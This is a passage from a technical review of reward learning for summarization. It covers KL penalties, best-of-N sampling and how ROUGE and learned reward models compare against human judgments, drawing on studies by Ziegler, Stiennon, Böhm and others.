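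Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They trained on a fixed set of conversations and derived rewards from people's reactions, such as the sentiment of their replies and how long they kept talking. An algorithm that learns from fixed data tends to overestimate the value of actions that are rare in that data, and it cannot correct the error by trying them. A learned reward can similarly overestimate the quality of unfamiliar summaries.

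The 2019 paper also splits the penalty into two parts, one for each of its purposes. Subtracting $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$ is the same as adding $\log \pi_{\text{start}}$ and subtracting $\log \pi$. The first part rewards text that is probable under the original model, and the second rewards variety. *Sequence Tutor* shows that with the first part alone, the best policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, so both parts are needed.

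### Setting the strength of the penalty

With unlimited training, the policy that maximizes the full reward has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

At β = 0.05, a summary that scores 0.1 higher than another gains a factor of $e^2$, or about 7, in relative probability, and one that scores a full point higher gains a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. With β this small, the reward model would dominate if training ran to completion, but training usually stops well before that. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible policy for a test task with a known reward and found that PPO was still well short of it after two million samples, although longer training closed most of the gap. How far a policy moves therefore depends on the length of training as well as on β.

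Small changes in β had large effects on KL divergence. When Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies of 1.3 billion parameters against the same reward model, the divergence was 3.8 nats at β = 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19.0 at 0.05. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts, but these values are not directly comparable with those of Stiennon and colleagues, who did not rescale their rewards to a variance of 1 as Ziegler and colleagues did.

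Even with the same β, different random starting conditions sometimes led to quite different KL divergences, which made runs hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let the program adjust β:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

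If the target KL divergence from the starting model is 10 nats and the policy's divergence is 15, the relative error is 0.5. The clip reduces this to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. When the divergence is below the target, β falls in the same way. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used targets of 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text, but kept β fixed for summarization.

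The penalty keeps text fluent whatever the reward favors. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment runs, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, and the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which labelers had been told to rate very low.

### Best-of-N

Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-N sampling, which requires no training of the policy. It draws *N* summaries from the supervised model, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The team sampled at temperature 0.7, which makes likely tokens somewhat more likely than they are under the model's own probabilities. They sent some of these summaries to labelers to collect data for later reward models.

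Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding 10 to each doesn't change which summary it picks. This makes it useful for comparing rewards on different scales, such as ROUGE and a learned reward, because there is no β to tune for each.

A formula gives its KL divergence from the supervised model:

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

To derive this formula, let *u* be the share of the model's summaries that score below a particular summary. Best-of-N selects that summary if the other *N* − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$, and the summary could be any of the *N* draws. Best-of-N therefore multiplies its original probability by $N u^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected summaries gives the formula.

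For *N* = 64, the divergence is log 64 − 63/64 = 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. It grows slowly, by at most about 0.7 nats each time *N* doubles. Reaching the final PPO policy's 14 nats would take about 3.3 million samples per post.

Stiennon and colleagues found that when a best-of-N policy and a PPO policy had the same average reward, people judged their summaries to be of similar quality, even though the PPO policy had a larger KL divergence from the supervised model. Some of PPO's changes to the text evidently did not raise the reward. The same KL divergence can therefore represent different amounts of optimization in the two methods.

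Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. In their counterexample, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula, however, gives 3.2 nats for *N* = 64 and keeps growing with *N*.

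The derivation fails there because it assumes that no two draws are the same. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For *N* = 64 and a δ of one in a million, this bound is 0.008 nats. A model can usually write a great many different summaries of a few dozen tokens, so 3.2 nats is probably close to the true figure for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. It could be too high for posts where the model often writes the same summary.

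### Collecting labels during training or between runs

As a policy improves, its summaries become less like those in the reward model's training data. The KL penalty slows this change. Ziegler and colleagues also addressed it with online collection, which means gathering labels during policy training. They trained the reward model once at the start and 19 more times during the run, each time starting from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far.

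A schedule set how many labels the program needed by each point in training. By the halfway point, it needed three quarters of the labels that would be collected after the initial set. Training paused if labelers fell behind. The program kept at least 1,000 requests outstanding to keep labelers supplied with work.

Ziegler and colleagues compared this with an offline version that collected all 60,000 labels on summaries from the original model. Labelers preferred the online policy's summaries about two thirds of the time. The researchers caution, however, that results varied considerably between runs and that repeating runs with human labelers was expensive. The two methods worked about equally well for the style tasks.

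Online collection was also hard to operate. A bug in labeling, reward training or policy training could stop all three, and researchers often had to switch to the offline version to find the bug. Quality control suffered most, because some of a careless labeler's answers might shape the reward model before the system identified that labeler. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they should collect labels in batches and keep the reward model fixed while the policy trained.

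In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues repeatedly sent a large batch of comparisons to labelers, trained a new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, and trained policies against it. They included some of those policies' summaries in later batches. They trained four generations of reward models, on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons. In about half of the comparisons added for the last generation, both summaries came from a policy trained against the third reward model.

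Collecting labels in batches gave the researchers time to check them, but the reward model stayed fixed during each training run. The final policies trained against the last reward model, which was never updated with labels on their summaries. During those runs, only the KL penalty limited how far the policies could move into text that the reward model had not seen.

### The cost of training

Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, or 40 GPUs running for eight days. That is about 28 seconds of one GPU's time for each of the one million summaries. The training uses four networks of the same size: the policy, the value function, the reward model and the starting model needed for the KL penalty. The 320 GPU-days exclude the language model's original training, the supervised training and the thousands of hours labelers spent on comparisons. Best-of-N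 avoids reinforcement learning but requires more computation each time it is used, since best-of-64 writes and scores 64 summaries to produce one.

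## How well ROUGE and learned rewards predict human judgments

Researchers can test a reward before training a model on it by using it to score summaries that people have already judged. Böhm and colleagues measured how closely these scores correlated with people's ratings. Stiennon and colleagues counted how often the higher-scoring summary in a pair was the one a labeler preferred. In both studies, the learned rewards predicted human judgments clearly better than ROUGE did on summaries like those they had trained on. Their results on other kinds of summaries are mixed.

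### Correlation with ratings

Böhm and colleagues compared the average ratings of their 2,500 summaries with each metric's scores, using two correlation coefficients. Pearson's measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely the two rankings of the summaries agree. Both run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Score | Needs a reference | Spearman | Pearson | Precision | Recall |
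|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.392 | 0.428 |
| ROUGE-2 | Yes | 0.259 | 0.278 | 0.408 | 0.444 |
| Similarity of BERT embeddings | Yes | 0.312 | 0.335 | 0.440 | 0.484 |
| Learned reward without BERT (recurrent network) | No | 0.318 | 0.335 | 0.481 | 0.524 |
| Learned reward with BERT, squared error | No | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.544 | 0.597 |
| Learned reward with BERT, pairwise loss | No | 0.505 | 0.531 | 0.556 | 0.608 |

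The figures for learned rewards are averages from five-fold cross-validation. Böhm and colleagues divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, using the other four to train the model and choose its settings, so no model was tested on summaries it had trained on.

Comparing a summary with the reference by the similarity of their embeddings should give credit for paraphrase, but it raised the Spearman correlation only to 0.312 with BERT and 0.329 with InferSent, another encoder. Exact word matching was therefore not ROUGE's only weakness. The learned reward reached 0.505 without using the reference. Much of that gain depended on BERT. When Böhm and colleagues replaced it with the convolutional and recurrent network, the correlation fell to 0.318, while changing the loss made a difference of only about 0.02. With 2,500 rated summaries to learn from, the model apparently needed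 pretraining on language.

A correlation of 0.505 still leaves a lot unexplained. By squared Pearson correlation, ROUGE-1 accounts for 9% of the variance in ratings and the best learned reward for 28%. Noise in the ratings explains some of the rest. If half of the variance in a single rating is noise, as Chaganty and colleagues estimated, even a perfect measure of quality would correlate at only about 0.82 with the average of two ratings, or 0.91 with the average of five. The learned reward's correlation was well below both figures.

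### Finding the good summaries

Correlation gives equal weight to the whole range of quality, but a reward is most useful if it identifies the best summaries. Böhm and colleagues therefore defined a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it ranked in the top two of the five summaries for its article. They put the metrics' scores on the same scale as the ratings and calculated precision and recall. Precision is the share of the summaries a metric scored as good that people also rated as good. Recall is the share of the summaries people rated as good that the metric also scored as good.

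Of the summaries ROUGE-2 marked as good, 40.8% were good (its precision), and it found 44.4% of all the good ones (its recall). Choosing two of each article's five summaries at random would find 40% of the good ones, so ROUGE-2 was hardly better than chance at this task. The learned reward had a precision of 55.6% and a recall of 60.8%. Böhm and colleagues also found that summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as those with lower ratings, whereas the learned reward's scores rose with the ratings.

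### A test on other systems' summaries

Cross-validation kept the test summaries separate from the training summaries, but both came from the same four systems and the same news dataset. Each system's output has recognizable patterns, such as repetition or long copied passages. A model could do fairly well by learning which patterns go with low ratings, but that would not help it judge a summarizer that makes different mistakes.

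*SUPERT* (Gao, Zhao and Eger, 2020) reports a much harder test of the same reward. Gao also worked on the 2019 study. The data came from the Text Analysis Conference of 2008 and 2009, where systems had to summarize ten news articles on one topic in at most 100 words. Each of the 92 topics had more than 50 machine summaries and four references. The human scores were Pyramid scores, which measure how much of the important content a summary covers.

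The learned reward had almost no correlation with these scores, with a Spearman coefficient of −0.001 for 2008 and 0.043 for 2009. ROUGE-1 reached 0.632 and 0.692. Even a simple comparison of word frequencies in the summary and the articles, which needs no reference summary, reached 0.330 and 0.395.

Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward's design, since Böhm and colleagues built it for single-document summaries. The ratings it learned from are another likely cause, because the crowd workers judged the quality of the language, apparently without seeing the article, while Pyramid scores measure content. The test therefore does not show that the reward would fail on new systems' summaries of single news articles, a task closer to the one it had in training.

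In the same results, ROUGE's correlation with human scores for individual summaries was more than twice as high as in the 2019 study. ROUGE was computed against four references instead of one, and the human scores measured content, which word overlap captures best. ROUGE's weakness at judging individual summaries therefore depends partly on the data, and is greatest on datasets with a single reference.

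### Agreement on pairs of summaries

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement, the share of pairs in which a metric gives the higher score to the summary that a labeler chose. Random guessing would give 50%. In each pair, the same model wrote both summaries of a post, with the same sampling settings, so a metric can't do well just by giving higher scores to the better of two systems. This setup also matches reinforcement learning, where the reward has to distinguish between summaries from one policy.

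The table gives agreement with a single labeler. The first two columns cover summaries of Reddit posts, the first by the supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters and the second by the policy of the same size trained on the learned reward. The last column covers summaries of news articles by a supervised model trained on news.

| Way of choosing | Supervised model | Trained policy | News |
|---|---|---|---|
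| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 67.5% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| Higher ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| More copying from the source | 56.4% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
| More probable under the supervised model | 54.3% | 47.3% | 47.6% |

When labelers compared two summaries from the supervised model, ROUGE predicted their choice no better than always picking the longer summary. On the trained policy's summaries, it did no better than chance. The supervised model's probabilities, which supervised training optimizes directly, predicted labelers' choices no better than ROUGE did. The larger reward model matched labelers' choices about as often as labelers matched each other's.

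The three studies' results are easier to compare as the share of summary pairs put in the same order as human judgments. If scores and ratings both followed bell curves, Böhm and colleagues' Pearson correlations would mean that ROUGE-1 ordered about 60% of pairs correctly and the learned reward about 68%, close to the figures for Reddit. On the Text Analysis Conference data, ROUGE-1 ordered about 75% of pairs correctly, and Böhm and colleagues' reward about half.

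### Why agreement falls when summaries are alike

The larger reward model agreed with labelers on about 70% of comparisons between the supervised model's summaries, but on about 62% of comparisons between the trained policy's. Labelers also agreed with each other less often, with the rate falling from about 71% to 60%, which suggests that the trained policy's summaries were harder to compare. Training makes high-scoring summaries more likely, so two samples from the trained policy tend to have the same strengths and to differ only in small ways or in matters of taste. The researchers themselves agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, between a supervised model's summary and a reference summary, but on only about 65% of the hardest, between two of the trained policy's summaries.

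A simple model shows how the two kinds of agreement are related. Suppose each labeler picks the better summary of a pair with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two labelers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If all pairs were equally hard, 70.8% agreement would mean that *p* is about 0.82, and 60.4% would mean about 0.73. In the Bradley-Terry model, the typical difference in quality between two summaries would then shrink from about 1.5 to 1.0.

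The formula also shows that a reward model can agree with labelers as often as they agree with each other and still make mistakes. A predictor that always picked the better summary would agree with a single labeler at rate *p*, or 82% of the time on the supervised model's summaries. If some pairs are easier to judge than others, this rate is lower, but it cannot fall below the labelers' own 71%. The reward model, at 69.7%, was about as reliable as one labeler. On summaries from the smaller supervised model, the majority vote of at least three labelers matched another labeler 74.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the reward model.

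A reward model's agreement might also fall because a policy trained against it will tend to produce summaries that it scores too highly, which should make its mistakes more common among the policy's samples. These figures do not show that effect, because the labelers' agreement fell by at least as much as the reward model's. However, the labelers' 60.4% has a standard error of 5.9 points, so the figures cannot rule the effect out.

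### Transfer to news

The reward models were trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries, so the news articles tested whether they generalized. The larger model agreed with labelers on 66.5% of pairs, nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). For the smaller model, the main text of "Learning to summarize from human feedback" gives 62.4%, but the full table in its appendix gives 64.8% and lists 62.4% as the figure for choosing the longer summary.

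The length rule did well, which complicates the result. Labelers tended to favor longer news summaries, and so did the reward model, which gave the longer summary the higher score in 64.7% of pairs. A model that had learned little except to favor length could have come within about four points of the actual result. However, the reward model seems to have learned more than this. On a small set of pairs with at least three labels each, it matched the majority's choice 80% of the time, while choosing the longer summary matched it only 57.5% of the time. The standard errors are 6 to 8 points, which implies that the set had only about 40 pairs.

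### Tests with altered summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested what a reward model responds to, which agreement rates do not show, by changing summaries in known ways and checking whether the score moved in the right direction. The figures below come from the paper's appendix, which is more detailed than the main text and differs from it by up to 3.4 points on some of these tests.

In one test, labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other labelers compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. The larger reward model gave the edited version a higher score in 83.7% of cases, and people preferred it in 85.6%. Some of these edits changed only a word or two. One summary wrongly said that the writer did not like a girl. When a labeler changed it to say that he still liked her, the score rose by 0.64, which in the Bradley-Terry model means a probability of about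 65% that people prefer the corrected version. But in another summary, where a friend had smashed the writer's phone, a labeler changed the loss of a good friend to the loss of a good phone, and the score fell by 0.64.

The larger reward model has a bias toward longer summaries that the average doesn't show. When an edit made the summary longer, the model scored the edited version higher 89.2% of the time, and people preferred it 88.6% of the time. For edits that made the summary shorter, the figures were 66.0% for the model and 76.2% for people. Judging from the averages, only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, so the bias has little effect on the overall figure. It could matter much more in training, where a policy can raise its score by writing longer summaries whenever the length limit allows.

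For the other tests, Stiennon and colleagues built pairs of summaries in which one should be better. The table shows how often each reward model gave that summary the higher score.

| Summary that should be better | Summary that should be worse | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
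| Three random sentences in order | Same sentences shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Post's title | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Post's title | Same title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary | Reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Reference summary | First two sentences of the post | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| Reference summary | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |
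| Reference summary | Three random sentences | 69.5% | 59.5% |

ROUGE-1 cannot detect swapped roles, as when a summary says "the man bit the dog" instead of "the dog bit the man". Both reward models nearly always detected this error, and they almost always recognized a title that belonged to a different post. They were less reliable on the order of sentences, which ROUGE largely ignores.

The question "What should I do?" was added only to summaries of posts from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not usually ask for advice. About two thirds of the time, the smaller model scored the summary higher with the pointless question than without it. The training data probably explains this, since most of its posts are about relationships and many end with a request for advice that a good summary should include. The smaller model seems to have learned to reward such questions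 whether or not the post asks one.

The larger model mostly avoided this mistake but did worse on repeated titles, scoring the doubled title higher about 42% of the time. It also scored three random sentences from the post higher than the reference about 40% of the time. Some of those references may have been poor, since Reddit users wrote them casually. But the larger model scored the reference higher less often against three opening sentences than against two, which fits the bias toward longer text that appeared in the edits. The larger reward model was more accurate overall but still had faults that a policy could exploit, some of them worse than the smaller model's.

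### More data and larger models

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8 points.

Accuracy improves slowly with more data. Increasing the number of comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000, or three doublings, adds about 3.3 points. If the trend continued, another 5 points would require about 1.5 million comparisons, more than 20 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected. A model about seven times as large would gain the same 5 points without any new labels. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, because disagreement between labelers limits any reward model's measured accuracy.

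Agreement with human judgments roughly follows the trend for model size. Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters is about 2.4 doublings, which should add about 4 percentage points. Agreement actually rose by 2.2 points on the supervised model's summaries, 4.9 on the trained policy's and 1.7 on news summaries.

### A good metric and a good reward

Böhm and colleagues aimed only to learn a reward, which can be narrower in scope than a metric. They never used their model to train a multi-document summarizer, so its failure on multi-document summaries is not a serious flaw.

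In other ways, a reward must meet stricter requirements than a metric. The policy changes in response to the reward and may start producing kinds of summaries that the accuracy test did not include. The size of score differences also affects how fast the policy learns, but agreement rates depend only on which score is higher.

Razin, Wang and colleagues analyzed this second effect mathematically in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Suppose a policy writes three summaries of a post equally often, and people would rank them A, B, C. One reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, in the right order. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, which puts C above B. The first model is perfectly accurate, but its scores are so close together that training hardly changes the policy. The second gets one of the three pairs wrong, but training with it moves the policy strongly toward A.

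Rescaling the scores would fix this example, but it would not fix a reward model that separates summaries well in general and barely distinguishes the ones a particular policy tends to produce. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$, where *v* is the variance of the reward over the policy's outputs. A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. They also proved that training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training it with a very inaccurate one. Because the variance depends on the policy's outputs, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

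Later experiments tested whether accuracy predicts results in practice, using chatbots and general tasks instead of summarization. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured how often reward models gave the best of several answers the highest score. They then used 113 of the models for best-of-16 sampling on mathematics, coding and other tasks. Accuracy on the benchmark correlated with the results at 0.87, as would be expected, since best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores.

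The results were different with PPO, which Malik and colleagues used to train the same starting model with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model was among the most accurate. Malik and colleagues concluded that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. Both OpenAI summarization studies had avoided the mismatch by building the policy and the reward model from the same language model.

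Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker relationship between a reward model's accuracy and how much a language model improved when trained with it. They trained four language models, each with 13 different reward models, and measured improvement with a separate reward model in place of human judgment. The rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

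Shang and colleagues' explanation is that some errors do more harm than others. Underrating an answer that already scores below average usually changes little, because training would make it less probable anyway. Misjudging an answer the policy almost never writes also has little effect. Some errors even help. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. The policy started out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one, so training on the true rewards made it settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. A version of accuracy that ignored some of the harmless errors usually predicted improvement better, but still not well.

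*R-Align* (2026) reports similar results for reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The correlation between their accuracy and the quality of the trained policies was between 0.22 and 0.38 on three benchmarks. On one benchmark, all the reward models were between 73% and 76% accurate. Such small differences make a weak correlation likely, even if accuracy matters a great deal over a wider range.

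The gap between ROUGE and the learned rewards was much larger in summarization. On the supervised model's summaries, ROUGE agreed with labelers 57% of the time and the larger reward model 70%, while guessing would give 50%. Malik and colleagues' results suggest that differences in accuracy matter most when accuracy is low, as ROUGE's is. The learned reward is therefore likely to be the better training target too, but confirming this would require training summarizers on each and having people judge the results.

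## Human trials of ROUGE against learned rewards as training targets

Two of the three studies had people compare summaries optimized for ROUGE with summaries optimized for a learned reward. Böhm and colleagues trained summarizers on each. Stiennon and colleagues instead used ROUGE and their reward models to choose among many summaries from one supervised model.

### Three extractive systems

Böhm and colleagues first compared three extractive systems, all trained with reinforcement learning. NeuralTD used the learned reward. Refresh, a 2018 system, used a combination of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and ExtAbsRL, without its rewording step, also used ROUGE. Five people rated the three summaries of each of 30 randomly chosen CNN/Daily Mail articles on a scale from 1 to 3. They were told to consider whether a summary contained the most important information and was concise.

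The table gives the results of this trial and of a second one with abstractive summaries. The ROUGE scores are for the full test set.

| Trial | System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average rating | Rated highest on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | NeuralTD | Learned | 39.6 | 2.52 | 21 of 30 articles |
| Extractive | Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 | 10 of 30 articles |
| Extractive | ExtAbsRL | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 | 2 of 30 articles |
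| Abstractive | ExtAbsRL | Learned | 39.2 | 2.20 | 15 of 20 articles |
| Abstractive | ExtAbsRL | ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 | 3 of 20 articles |

In the extractive trial, people ranked the systems in the opposite order from ROUGE. The differences in ratings were statistically significant, with p = 0.0088 for NeuralTD against Refresh. ROUGE normally ranks whole systems well, so this result is more surprising than its weakness at judging single summaries. Böhm and colleagues attribute ExtAbsRL's high ROUGE scores to the length of its summaries, which averaged 94.5 tokens, compared with 85.6 for NeuralTD and 83.4 for Refresh. In this range, longer summaries tend to get higher ROUGE F-scores.

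Repetition explains only a little of ExtAbsRL's poor rating. Four of its 30 summaries contained redundant sentences, and those four had an average rating of 1.2. Excluding them would raise the system's average to about 1.73, still far below the other two systems' averages.

People preferred NeuralTD's summaries, but the trial does not show that the reward was the reason. Unlike the other systems, NeuralTD also trains separately on each test article and receives a bonus for selecting the article's first three sentences. Selecting all three earns 1.5 points whatever the reward model's score. Opening sentences are popular with readers of these articles. Stiennon and colleagues later found that their labelers rated lead-3, the first three sentences, above the reference summaries. The trial did not include lead-3 or a version of NeuralTD with only the bonus, so it cannot separate the effect of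 the human ratings from the effect of favoring the opening.

A version of NeuralTD trained on ROUGE would not have been a fair control. NeuralTD trains on the test article itself, so the ROUGE version would have needed that article's reference summary, which the other systems did not have.

### One system with two rewards

The abstractive trial is better evidence because ExtAbsRL produced both sets of summaries, with a different reward for each. Three people rated two summaries of each of 20 articles, this time also considering grammar and whether the summary was faithful to the article. Summaries from the version trained with the learned reward averaged 2.20, and those from the original averaged 1.75 (p = 0.0057). The learned-reward summaries were rated higher on 15 articles, lower on three and the same on two.

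Because the trial used only 20 articles, a simple check is to ignore the size of the ratings and count the articles on which each reward did better. The learned reward did better on 15 and ROUGE on 3. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the advantage is uncertain, since a 95% confidence interval for the learned reward's share of the 18 decided articles runs from about 61% to 94%. That interval accounts for the choice of articles but not the choice of raters, and three raters are a small sample of readers.

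Some of the improvement came from less repetition. Six of the ROUGE-trained summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of those trained on the learned reward. The crowd workers whose ratings trained the reward had judged redundancy, so it makes sense that the reward discouraged it. A simple rule against repeated sentences might have achieved part of the gain but could not have achieved all of it, since at least nine of the 15 wins were on articles where the ROUGE-trained summary had no redundant sentences.

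The learned reward did not fix errors in rewording, because it trained only the part of ExtAbsRL that selects sentences. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after his opponent Floyd Mayweather had arrived late for a workout, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. Böhm and colleagues suggest that such errors help explain why the abstractive summaries received lower ratings than the best extractive ones.

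The two versions also limited summary length differently. In training, the original system received no reward for sentences beyond the number in the reference, which discouraged long summaries. Böhm and colleagues' version stopped at 1.2 times the reference's length. This was close to the original's typical length, so the learned reward's win was probably not just due to longer summaries. But the rule gave their version information about the right length for each test article, which the original lacked.

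The stopping rule also conflicts with the paper's subtitle, *Learning to Summarise Without References*. The subtitle fits NeuralTD but not the abstractive system, whose rewording component also learned from references. A fixed limit of about 67 tokens, 1.2 times the average reference length, could replace the rule, but Böhm and colleagues did not report testing one.

They also say in their abstract that the learned reward produced higher-rated summaries than the best supervised systems. Neither trial included a supervised system, so this is an indirect comparison across studies with different raters. It relies on earlier reports that people preferred Refresh and ExtAbsRL to the supervised system by See and colleagues.

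Böhm and colleagues describe two earlier rewards that replaced ROUGE, one for summaries that help readers answer questions about the article and one for using words that the article does not contain. Neither led to higher human ratings than the leading systems of the time. Their own result is therefore some evidence that learning from human judgments matters, though it is limited to choosing sentences from news articles, with one reference per article for ROUGE.

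### Choosing among up to 2,048 summaries

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with three reward models using best-of-N sampling. Two were their final models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the third was an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about three quarters as many comparisons. They used each metric to select the highest-scoring of up to 2,048 summaries written by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, and labelers judged the selected summaries.

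When the highest-scoring of *N* summaries is selected, a larger *N* always raises the average score. If the score tracks quality well, labelers should also like the selected summaries more. With ROUGE, labelers' preference peaked at a smaller *N* and a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models. Quality also fell much faster as *N* increased past the peak.

ROUGE did worse than the reward models in this test, even though it compared the candidates with the post author's own summary and the reward models were given only the post and the candidates. However, an exact copy of that reference summary gets the highest possible ROUGE score, so perfectly optimizing ROUGE would produce summaries only as good as those the Reddit users wrote. A learned reward can score a better summary above the reference.

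Length is unlikely to explain why the reward models did better than ROUGE. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of ordinary samples from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, ROUGE scored the longer summary higher 58.6% of the time, while the two final reward models did so 52.6% and 54.3% of the time. These figures do not cover the extreme scores that best-of-2,048 selects.

The choice of judges favored the reward models, which had been trained on comparisons by the same pool of labelers, so some of the models' advantage may reflect those labelers' tastes. Böhm and colleagues recruited their raters separately from the crowd workers who had provided the training data, so their trials are less open to this objection.

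### The missing training run

Stiennon and colleagues did not train a policy on ROUGE with PPO. Best-of-N is only a partial substitute because it selects from summaries the supervised model generates. Even at *N* = 2,048, the KL divergence from that model is at most about 6.6 nats, compared with 18 for the final PPO policy of the same size.

A PPO run could have changed the comparison in either direction. A policy trained on ROUGE could learn faults that the supervised model rarely shows, such as the broken sentences that Paulus and colleagues found. But best-of-N may exaggerate the harm from random errors in ROUGE, because picking the highest of 2,048 scores favors summaries that ROUGE happens to overrate. In training, such errors partly cancel out.

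In the reviews that the machine learning conference NeurIPS published for *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer objected that the submission criticized ROUGE without testing it as a training target. The reviewer argued that there would be no point in using human feedback if reinforcement learning on ROUGE gave similar results. The reviewer later raised the paper's score from 6 to 7 because the authors had addressed "one of my major concerns", but did not say which one. The published paper includes the best-of-N comparison, which partly answers the objection.

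The same reviewer suggested that ROUGE might agree well with human judgments, since the new models did well on both. The published results support this only for news, where the models trained on human feedback had higher ROUGE scores than supervised models that had also trained only on Reddit posts, and labelers preferred their summaries. On Reddit posts, labelers also preferred the summaries from the models trained on human feedback, but those models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models. Böhm and colleagues also found that training with a learned reward lowered ROUGE scores and raised human ratings.

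### Overlap rewards with better references

The studies from 2019 and 2020 tested ROUGE with a single reference summary, often a poor one. Later work suggests that overlap metrics can do better with good references, although most of that work studied how chatbots follow instructions, not summarization.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU with users' preferences on 889 pairs of chatbot answers. BLEU measures how many of a candidate's n-grams appear in the reference and penalizes candidates that are too short. Other language models wrote the reference answers. With five references, BLEU agreed with the users on 74.2% of pairs. Two large reward models agreed with them on 76.7% and 77.6%, and choosing the longer answer matched their preference on 65.1%.

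Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. It was over 72% with one reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 60.9%, below the length rule, with one from a model of half a billion parameters. ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU when both used a single reference from Claude, whereas ROUGE agreed with labelers on only 57% of the Reddit pairs. Better references probably explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differ. The two chatbot answers usually came from different models, which makes the better one easier to identify than when both come from the same model.

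Chang and colleagues then trained models on BLEU and on a reward model, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm related to PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of training a value function. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), Jiang, Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GRPO and a newer reward model. The table shows average scores on instruction-following benchmarks, which relied largely on AI judges. The two studies used different benchmarks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

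| Study | Starting model | Supervised training | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
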